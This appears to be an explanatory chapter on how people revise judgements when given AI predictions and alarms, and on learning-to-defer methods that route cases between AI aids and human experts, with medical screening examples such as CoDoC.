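Someone who knows how accurate an aid is can still misjudge a particular case. A common mistake is to assume that if an aid catches 90% of the cases with a condition, then 90% of its alarms are true. In the example with a base rate of 1%, only 8% of the alarms are true. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because it leaves out how common the condition is.

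The classic evidence comes from *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973), in which people read short personality sketches supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some people heard that the pool held 70 engineers, and others that it held 30. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave nearly the same probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people judge how closely a sketch resembles their idea of an engineer, which doesn't depend on how many engineers are in the pool.

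People do not always neglect the base rate. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, pointed out flaws in the earlier evidence and ran an experiment designed to avoid them. People who were inexperienced or had no money at stake neglected the base rate, but the evidence for everyone else was less clear.

One remedy is to replace percentages with counts of cases, called natural frequencies. In the 1% example, 10 cases out of 1,000 have the condition and the aid flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 990, so 9 of its 108 alarms are true. In *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning*, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined results from 35 articles and estimated that counts raise the share of people who solve such problems from about 4% to about 24%. Most people still get the answer wrong, so it would be safer to tell users directly what share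 of the alarms are true in their own setting.

### When ignoring alarms is the right response

People also sometimes ignore an aid because it has raised many false alarms. This "cry-wolf" effect can be a mistake or a sound response, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If only 10% of alarms are true, the odds against each one are 9 to 1. A person with no other evidence should then ignore every alarm if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and act on every alarm if a miss is 20 times as bad.

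In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. The other 10% or so responded to all of them or to none.

Most of these students were probability matching. The table shows what that costs when 25 alarms in 100 are true and the person can't tell which:

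| Policy | Correct responses | Cost if both errors are equally bad | Cost if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 75 | 25 | 250 |
| Respond to a random 25% | 62.5 | 37.5 | 206 |
| Respond to every alarm | 25 | 75 | 75 |

The matcher responds to too many alarms when the errors are equally bad and to too few when misses are much worse.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of alarms. In the first experiment, 56 students monitored product quality in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. The alarm system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied only the share of faulty products, from about 5% to about 82%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Students practised with feedback and then saw the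 system's actual numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, so they did not have to work out the share of true alarms from the base rate.

Students lost the same number of points for either kind of error, so the best policy was to ignore all alarms if fewer than half were true. By the second half of the experiment, students in the 10% group responded to only about 16% of alarms, and those in the 70% and 90% groups responded to almost all. Of the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were true, only 16 ignored nearly all of them, while another 16 responded to some and three to nearly all. Those in the 30% group who responded to some alarms did so 47% of the time. With no way to pick out the true alarms, they could expect to be right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% by ignoring every alarm.

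A green light became less reliable as faults became more common. In the group where 90% of alarms were true, a green light was wrong 59% of the time, so the best policy was to treat every product as faulty. Only two students in that group did so almost every time.

In later experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students check the underlying data before responding. Most students then checked alarms instead of ignoring them, even when only 10% were true. Making the check more laborious changed little, but when students also had a third task, those with 10% true alarms went back to ignoring most of them. Students also checked more when 30% of alarms were true than when 70% were, although always choosing the more likely answer would have produced the same error rate in both cases. They seem to have feared missing a fault more than raising a false alarm, even though the penalties were equal.

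Other experiments give conflicting results on how readily people learn to ignore a useless warning. In Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but they kept responding to warnings that carried no information, especially when the display combined the warning with the data they were judging. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), by contrast, people tended to ignore cues of little or no use and relied only on highly valid ones. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't reliably make people ignore an aid, and people who do ignore it may be right to do so.

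### Separate weights for old and new evidence

Grether's experiment used a more general version of Bayes' rule, which can describe both kinds of mistake. It raises each part of the odds formula to a power:

odds after the evidence = (odds before the evidence)^*v* × (likelihood ratio)^*w*

Here *v* is the weight on the person's prior belief and *w* is the weight on the new evidence. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. A weight below 1 means the person gives that belief or evidence too little influence, and a weight of 0 means they ignore it.

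The table applies the rule to two conflicts with an aid that has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In the first, one case in a hundred has the condition, the person has no other evidence, and the aid answers "present". In the second, the person is 80% sure that the condition is present, and the aid answers "absent". The last two columns give the person's resulting belief that the condition is present.

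| Weight on prior belief (*v*) | Weight on aid's answer (*w*) | Rare condition, aid answers "present" | Person 80% sure of "present", aid answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 47% | 18% |
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 23% | 40% |

If both errors are equally bad, the person should override the aid in the first conflict and follow it in the second. Someone who completely ignores the base rate accepts the alarm in the first conflict, because they believe it is 90% likely to be true. Someone who gives the aid's answer half the weight it deserves overrides the aid in the second conflict, although the aid is right 69% of the time.

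In the last row, the person underweights both parts equally and still makes the right choice in both conflicts. With equal costs, the choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights. To override this aid, a person's own odds of being right must exceed 9^(*w*/*v*), or 90% confidence if the weights are equal. This threshold falls to 75% if they give the aid half as much weight as their own view, and rises to almost 99% if they give it twice as much.

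Underweighting both parts can also change the choice when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the person should act when the condition is more than 17% likely. After the rare alarm, the condition is only 8% likely, so acting still isn't worthwhile, but the person in the last row estimates 23% and acts.

### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

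*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) estimated these weights for professionals. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and gave the probability of various abnormalities. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. That opinion could be wrong, but the main results were similar with other definitions of the correct answer.

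Measuring how a radiologist revises a belief requires that radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. Another group of 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it.

The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but did not become more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and fell when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range.

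In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction only 0.26. With these weights, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a radiologist who is 66% sure that there is no abnormality would override an AI prediction that favours one by 9 to 1. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, overriding it would be justified only if the radiologist were more than 90% sure.

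Underweighting the AI's prediction can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who gives their own view its full weight and the AI too little can only benefit from seeing its prediction. Such a person adjusts their judgement in the right direction but not far enough, so any change in their decision is correct.

The harm came from a second mistake, double counting. The radiologists and the AI looked at the same X-ray, so their evidence overlapped, but in the best-fitting model radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Models in which they allowed for the overlap fitted much worse. Amin and colleagues study the same kind of double counting with shared cues.

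Together, the two mistakes can make a radiologist react too little to one prediction and too much to another. Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20% likely, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, favours it by 9 to 1. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises to 34%. If the AI's evidence is independent, it should rise to 69%. But if the prediction rests mostly on a shadow the radiologist has already considered, it may add evidence of only 1.5 to 1. The probability should then rise only to 27%, so 34% is an overreaction.

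A radiologist can even revise in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has an abnormality, and a radiologist who has seen the same shadow as the AI puts the chance at 40%. An AI probability of 30% may be a reason to lower that estimate, even though it looks like evidence for an abnormality because it is above one in ten. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, but using the AI correctly would have lowered them on average.

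Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by how neglecting the overlap was predicted to affect radiologists' revisions. Where it was predicted to make them revise in the right direction but too little, seeing the AI brought their probabilities an average of 9.5 percentage points closer to the correct answer. Where it was predicted to make them revise in the wrong direction, their probabilities ended up an average of 4.2 points further away. Results varied widely between radiologists, and 48% did better with the AI.

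### Strong beliefs move furthest

The radiologists saw a probability, but many aids give only a verdict. The age-guessing experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* shows how people respond to a verdict. Participants estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21, then saw the AI's answer ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and estimated it again. Excluding rounds in which time ran out, the 377 participants gave 60,252 pairs of estimates.

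The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were right 62% of the time and their revised answers 66%, so most people would have done better to copy the AI. Participants left their belief unchanged in 79% of cases, and 32 of them never changed it.

When participants revised their beliefs, the size of the change depended on their initial belief. The table compares the average revised belief after the AI answered "over 21" with the result of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75, because the AI gave that answer for 82.5% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21. The last three columns show the results of three models fitted to the data.

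| Belief in "over 21" before | People's average belief after | Bayes' rule | Weighted Bayes' rule | Contraction rule | Inertial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 32% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| About 45% | About 53% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| About 95% | About 95% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

People who were nearly certain that someone was under 21 moved by 29 percentage points on average, over seven times as far as Bayes' rule would take them. People who were unsure moved by about 8 points, a third as far as the rule would take them. Similarly, when the AI answered "under 21", people who were nearly certain that someone was 21 or older lowered their average belief from 97.6% to 77.6%, while Bayes' rule gives 91%.

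The weighted Bayes' rule is Grether's rule with an added term for a general leaning towards one answer. The estimated weights were 0.78 on the person's own belief and 0.51 on the AI's answer, which implies that people underweighted the AI. But no choice of weights reproduces the pattern well. Multiplying odds changes a probability most when it is near the middle and hardly at all near 0% or 100%, whereas people did the reverse.

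Two other models fit better. In the contraction rule, people average their own belief with a fixed belief that represents the AI's answer. After "over 21", the estimated weights were 70% on their own belief and 30% on a belief of 85%. In the inertial rule, people change their belief only if it is incompatible with the AI's answer. After "over 21", they don't move if they already think "over 21" is more likely than not. Otherwise, they move 56% of the way to 50%, the nearest belief compatible with "more likely over 21".

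The contraction and inertial rules each captured about 91% of the predictable variation in people's revised beliefs, compared with 42% for the weighted Bayes' rule. But the weighted Bayes' rule was the best of the three models for 38% of individuals, a larger share than for either of the others.

### Why the correct revision is uncertain

Bayes' rule gives no single correct answer for the participants who knew nothing about the AI's error rates. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 45% chance that someone is over 21, and the AI then says "over 21". The participant should move to 80% if the AI gives that answer about five times as often for people over 21 as for people under 21, but stay at 45% if it gives that answer equally often for both. Any revision from a belief between 0% and 100% is correct for some likelihood ratio. A belief of exactly 0% or 100% should not change, because no finite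 likelihood ratio can move it.

Even the error rates that the other participants saw don't fully determine how far to revise a judgement, because those rates are averages over all the photographs. A participant who thinks a face looks very young needs to know how often the AI answers "over 21" for faces that look very young to them. If the AI gives that answer six times as often for such faces when the person really is over 21 as when they aren't, a 2.5% belief that the person is over 21 should rise to 13%, instead of the 7% that the average rates imply.

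People's stated probabilities may also be more extreme than their accuracy justifies. Participants' first answers were right only 62% of the time, yet about 14% of them put the chance of "over 21" at 96% or more. Suppose that when people say 2.5%, the person in the photograph is really over 21 in a quarter of cases. The Bayesian calculation should then start from 25%, which gives a revised probability of 48%. The average revision to 32% looks like an overreaction when measured from 2.5%, but it would be too small in this case.

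Learning the error rates hardly changed how people revised their beliefs and did not make their final answers more accurate. Participants who knew the rates estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68%, and those who didn't estimated it at 67%.

Some of the figures were also easy to misread. The AI correctly classified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21, but its "over 21" answers were right 73% of the time and its "under 21" answers 80%. Participants thought "over 21" was the more reliable answer whether or not they knew the error rates, so the rates can't be the only cause of the mistake. But anyone who confused the two kinds of percentage would have taken the rates as confirming it.

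The weight individuals gave the AI's answers did depend on their beliefs about it. In a version of the inertial rule that lets people interpret the answers differently, people who thought the AI was ten percentage points more accurate gave its answers about 3 points more weight. People who were ten points more confident in their own first judgements gave the AI's answers about 3 points less weight.

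### Underweighting on average, overreacting in particular cases

In both experiments, people gave the AI too little weight on average but sometimes revised their judgement too far. Radiologists overreacted to evidence they had already used, while people in the photograph experiment overreacted when the AI contradicted a strong belief. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also reanalyses the radiologists' data and finds signs that they reacted to contradiction in a similar way. When the AI was fairly confident, they revised their judgement most if the AI contradicted an extreme belief.

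An employer therefore can't use an average weight to decide whether to encourage people to trust an aid more. That advice would help someone who is unsure and barely revises their judgement when the aid disagrees, but it would do harm where a radiologist is already counting the same shadow twice.

A large revision also doesn't necessarily change what a person does. Someone who moves from 2.5% to 32% still thinks "under 21" is more likely, so if both errors are equally bad, they override the AI, as Bayes' rule recommends. Smaller revisions lead to the more harmful mistakes. By Bayes' rule with the average error rates, anyone who starts above 27% should switch to the AI's answer, but under the contraction rule fitted to the data, only people who start above 35% do. Someone who starts at 30% will override the AI when they should follow it.

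If one error is worse than the other, the large revisions matter too. Suppose that wrongly answering "under 21" is ten times as bad as wrongly answering "over 21". A person should then answer "over 21" whenever its probability is above 9%. Someone who starts at 2.5% and follows Bayes' rule reaches 7% and overrides the AI, but the average participant moves to 32% and would accept the AI's answer.

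## Can a machine decide which cases a person should judge?

An aid can settle some cases itself and hand the rest to a person. On online platforms, for example, software filters out posts that plainly break the rules, and human moderators judge the others. Nobody can override the aid on the cases it settles, so the way it chooses which cases to hand over is important.

### Abstaining when the aid is unsure

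In selective prediction, the choice depends only on the aid's confidence. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If the aid's most likely answer has probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the aid should abstain when:

*p* < 1 − *c*

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It uses a threshold based on expected loss and adds abstaining as an option.

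The calibrated aid is 97.5% confident in 80 of its answers and 60% confident in the other 20. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each abstention as a loss of 0.2, the aid should answer the first 80 cases and abstain on the rest. Two errors and 20 abstentions give a total loss of 2 + 4 = 6, compared with 10 if the aid answers everything. If the loss for abstaining is more than 0.4, the aid should answer every case.

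A clinic that can't assign a penalty to abstaining may still know how many cases its staff can read. It can fix the share of cases on which the aid abstains and have it abstain where its confidence is lowest. With a limit of 10 cases in 100, this aid would abstain on half of its doubtful cases and make 6 errors in the other 90.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, an aid might be 90% confident whenever it calls a lesion benign, but right only 75% of the time. With *c* = 0.2, the aid would never abstain on these lesions. A threshold of 95% for "benign" alone would send them all for review.

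### Allowing for the person's mistakes

Chow's rule ignores what happens after the aid abstains. If a person then has to decide, it matters how well that person judges cases of this kind. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, in which the aid's choice depends on the person's accuracy as well as its own. The best rule is to hand over case *x* when:

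P(person correct | *x*) − cost of asking > the aid's highest class probability

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this for the case where asking the person carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, and noted that a penalty for asking is easy to add. If some errors are worse than others, the aid should compare expected losses instead of probabilities.

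Madras and colleagues give the example of an aid that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but still better than the doctor. The table shows a similar case with invented numbers. Overall, the aid is right 90% of the time and the doctor is right 80% of the time.

| Type of lesion | Cases | Aid right | Doctor right | Chow's rule (*c* = 0.2) | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 57 (95%) | 48 (80%) | Aid | Aid |
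| Without pigment | 20 | 15 (75%) | 13 (65%) | Doctor | Aid |
| Patient's history is relevant | 20 | 18 (90%) | 19 (95%) | Aid | Doctor |

Chow's rule gets only 88 of the 100 cases right, fewer than the aid would alone, if *c* is set at 0.2, which seems a natural choice because the doctor is wrong in 20% of all cases. The doctor then gets the lesions without pigment, which the doctor judges less accurately than the aid does, and the aid keeps the ones where the doctor would do better. The deferral rule gets 91 right. Its benefit over the aid alone is small, so if asking the doctor counts as more than a twentieth of an error, the aid should keep all the cases.

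Madras and colleagues prove that abstaining is a special case of deferral in which the person does equally well on every case. They also point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased aid should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

### Training an aid to defer

The aid has to estimate both probabilities in the rule from past cases with a record of the correct answer and the person's answer. The obvious goal is to minimise the number of cases answered wrongly, whether by the aid or the person.

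Standard training methods can't minimise the number of errors directly. They adjust a model in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. A small step usually changes no answers, so the number of errors stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore replace this count with a surrogate loss, a smooth function that changes a little with every step.

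Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "hand over" as one more possible answer. The model gives each option a score and converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss for one case is:

−ln(share of the correct answer) − *m* × ln(share of "hand over")

Here *m* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. If the person was wrong, only the first term remains, and training pushes the aid towards the correct answer. If the person was right, training also raises the share of "hand over".

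With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, average loss is lowest when each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + P(person correct), and the share of "hand over" is P(person correct) divided by the same number. Suppose a lesion without pigment has a 75% chance of being benign and the doctor has a 65% chance of being right. The shares are then 45% for "benign", 15% for "malignant" and 39% for "hand over", so the aid answers. If the lesion has a 90% chance of being benign and the doctor has a 95% chance of being right, the shares are 46%, 5% and 49%, so the aid hands the case over. In both cases, choosing the largest share gives the same decision as the deferral rule.

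A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it recovers the optimal rule. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent.

Consistency guarantees little when the model is too simple to fit every pattern. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the cases fall into two groups, and the person judges the larger group perfectly. The aid can separate the answers only with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups. An aid trained without regard to the person ends up with a compromise line that fits both groups badly. An aid that learns to classify and defer at the same time can fit its line to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

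Mozannar and other colleagues showed in 2023 that the 2020 surrogate can miss a perfect solution even when a permitted model could achieve one, according to Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025). They proposed a surrogate without this fault but could not establish whether it was consistent in the original sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) supplied losses with both properties, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gave similar guarantees for choosing among several experts.

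### Several experts, and experts who change

With several experts, the aid should compare its highest class probability with the best expert's chance of being right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that a surrogate loss can be consistent and still train badly here. If the loss has a term for every expert who was right, a case that ten experts got right pushes down the scores of wrong options 11 times as hard as a case that none got right. Training therefore gives the least weight to the cases where no expert can help the aid.

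Rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert avoids this, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts and can hide a rare specialist. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the class probabilities and each expert's accuracy separately. On a standard set of clothing images, their method did better than the extended 2020 surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons.

Training can also be expensive, because most methods need every expert's answer to every training case. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, ask at most one expert about each case and favour questions whose answers could still change the deferral rule. Their method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. When the experts are models that an organisation is also training, learning where to send cases can take more graded data than learning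 to answer them, as Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*.

People also go off shift, get tired and improve with practice. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the available experts and their accuracy change from case to case. After each case, the system gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was right, not on how anyone else would have done. It therefore has to choose at random occasionally, to test whether an expert it rarely uses has become the better choice. Under the paper's assumptions, the average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. In a hospital, however, random choices would mean sometimes sending a patient to a doctor who seems less likely to be right.

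Another recent proposal is to choose both which expert to ask and what extra information to give them. Extra information is worth buying only if it reduces the expert's expected error by more than its price, and it may change which expert is best to ask. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, show that a natural training method can lead to the wrong combination of expert and information.

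Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, because the advice is expensive. The second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. A surrogate that multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice can rank each expert by 2√(cost without advice × cost with advice). That gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system chooses the second. The expensive advice raises the first expert's score even though the best choice doesn't use it.

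### A test in breast and tuberculosis screening

Two deferral methods can be equally accurate but leave doctors with very different amounts of work. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) compared two such methods for detecting fluid around the lungs. Both had an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines the hit rate with the share of "present" answers that are correct). The standard method handed 69% of patients to a doctor, while the one that also allowed for uncertainty in the model handed over 36%.

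Many hospitals can't retrain the aid they use, because it is a regulated product or belongs to someone else. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC for this situation (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). CoDoC leaves the aid unchanged and uses only the aid's score for each image. The hospital first decides how much weight to give to hits and false alarms. CoDoC then learns from past cases at which scores clinicians did better than the aid, and it hands new cases with those scores to a clinician. Since few patients have the disease, CoDoC smooths the estimates so that a handful of cases can't determine the result.

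The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. Normally, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. In the table, CoDoC either accepts the aid's answer or sends the mammogram through this whole process. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 64.9% | 6.1% | 1.93 |
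| Usual reading process | 67.6% | 3.9% | 2.22 |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 4.9% | 2.21 |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 3.1% | 2.34 |

The last row is better than the usual process on both measures and cuts readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Google DeepMind (2023) reports 25% fewer false alarms, though the rates in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth. The third row is less impressive because its d′ is no higher than that of the usual process. It finds one more cancer for every 18 extra false alarms, and readers might have achieved the same by lowering their own cutoff, but with far more work.

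A second test used another developer's aid and mammograms from New York. CoDoC matched the single reader's hit rate of 96.7% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 15.5% to 9.1%, with about half as many readings. The test included only about 30 cancers, so the hit rate is uncertain.

Deferral helped less with tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial aids on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, using half of them to train CoDoC and half to test it. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three aids but brought no significant improvement for the two strongest. Even when the researchers trained it on the test cases, which should exaggerate its success, it gained almost nothing with those two. The radiologists were clearly better than these aids at hardly any scores, so a rule based only on the score could gain little by deferring to them.

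CoDoC could adapt to a new clinic with little data. The British aid performed worse when the researchers moved it to an American clinic, but 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to do better than both the aid and the clinicians. In Britain, CoDoC also worked with readers whose past answers were not in its training data.

All these tests were simulations on past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies, but later research mostly concerns other ways of dividing the work. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports that using AI as an additional reader, which doesn't settle cases alone, raised early detection of breast cancer by 5% to 13%. A meta-analysis by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that using AI to sort cases consistently halved radiologists' workload without missing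 more cancers. Replacing the second reader with AI, however, may create more disagreements for people to settle. Screening programmes have still not widely adopted AI, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### Handing over part of a case

A person can judge just part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scored every aspect, and a rule decided which ones a person should also judge. The aim was to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that the paper's reviewers had given it.

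In the simplest form of the rule, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

(effect of the human judgement on the final score)² × (variation in human judgements that the AI's scores don't explain)

If the AI rates every paper's clarity two points too high but ranks the papers in the same order as people do, subtracting two points corrects the error, and nobody needs to judge clarity. If the AI gives nearly every paper the same score for evidence while people's judgements vary widely, it is worth asking a person to judge the evidence, provided that evidence affects the final score.

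Tan and colleagues tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. The average error was 0.475 points with GPT-5-mini's scores for all ten aspects and human judgements on three, compared with 0.481 with human judgements on all ten and no AI scores. The AI's scores alone gave an error of about 0.70, even after a statistical model had corrected them. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini directly whether to accept papers, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 that the conference had rejected.

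The size of the predicted gap between the AI's score and a person's was a poor guide to which aspects people should judge. Choosing the two aspects with the largest gaps gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than choosing two by the best rule. A large gap may come from a constant bias that is easy to correct. This result is consistent with the advice to recheck cases on which a person and a yes-or-no aid disagree, because in those cases the person has already answered and one of the two must be wrong.

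The best rule selected evidence, originality and significance for every paper. A conference could therefore ask reviewers about those three aspects without applying a rule to each paper. The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects, regardless of the formula's output.

A language model extracted the human judgements from written reviews by the same people who gave the scores to be predicted, which probably inflates the results. In a stricter test, the judgements came from one reviewer and the target was the average score from the others. Human judgements on three aspects gave 89% to 94% of the benefit of adding all ten to the AI's scores. Tan and colleagues make no claim about time saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper however many questions they answer.

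### Deferral compared with override

An aid can use the strength of its own evidence to decide which cases to defer, while a person who sees only its yes or no doesn't have that information. In the running example, with an even base rate and equal costs, a person who reads all 100 cases and optimally overrides the aid's verdicts reaches 91.8% accuracy. If the aid instead hands over only the cases in which it is less than 80% confident, the person reads about 20 cases and accuracy is 92.7%. Accuracy would reach 93.7% if the person read all 100 cases, saw the strength of the aid's evidence in each, and weighted it perfectly.

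Deferral also avoids relying on people to know when to trust their own judgment. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared deferral in both directions for a severe lung condition on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read the X-ray first and passed doubtful cases to a physician, and 82.4% when the physician read first and passed doubtful cases to the AI. The second figure is lower than the AI's 84.7% alone. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is not certain.

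The aid is at a disadvantage because it must choose which cases to refer without access to what the person would notice. A clerk who learns that a loan applicant has just lost their job can override an approval. An aid without that information would decide the case itself, and the clerk would never see it. At best, the aid can use past records to identify the kinds of applicants about whom clerks often have useful information.

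Those records are another requirement. In the lesion example, when the patient's history is relevant, the doctor is right in 95% of cases and the aid in 90%. If their errors are independent, it takes about 220 graded cases of that kind for the difference to be twice its standard error. Since only one case in five is of that kind, the hospital would need around 1,100 graded cases in all. A person needs to know the same accuracies to override an aid well, but can start without a training set.

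Once deferral is in use, the records contain the person's answers only for the cases the aid hands over. If the person gets better at the other cases, the records won't show it.

The person may also become less accurate. In the running example, the aid is right on 66% of the 20 cases it hands over, so deferral helps only if the person is right on more than 66% of them. The calculation assumed that the person is right on 80%, as usual, but cases that are hard for the aid may be hard for people too. If the person is right on only 60% of them, overall accuracy falls to 88.8%, below that of the aid alone.

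People who receive only selected cases also need a different cutoff. Suppose 1% of all women have cancer, but 10% of those the aid refers to a reader do, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. For a reader with a d′ of 1.68, the best cutoff is 1.4 standard deviations lower for the referred women than for all women. With the old cutoff, the reader would find 30% of the cancers among the referred women. The lower cutoff raises this to 82%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 22%. The CoDoC tests can't show whether readers would adjust their cutoff, because their answers came from ordinary work in which they read everyone's images.

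Responsibility is clearer when a person can override the aid. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that clinicians have no legal duty to follow an aid merely because it is more accurate on average, and should not be liable for using their discretion reasonably. It also argues that clinicians remain responsible for what case-sorting software misses. That rule is harsh if the clinician never saw the case. It would be fairer to hold the hospital responsible for cases the aid decides alone, since the hospital chose to let it decide them.

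Whoever is responsible needs a way to find the aid's errors. Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random share of cases a full human review, which would also supply records that would otherwise be missing because of deferral. In the running example, the aid is wrong on about 4% of the cases it keeps. A review of 500 of them should find about 21 errors, or about 42 if the error rate has doubled.
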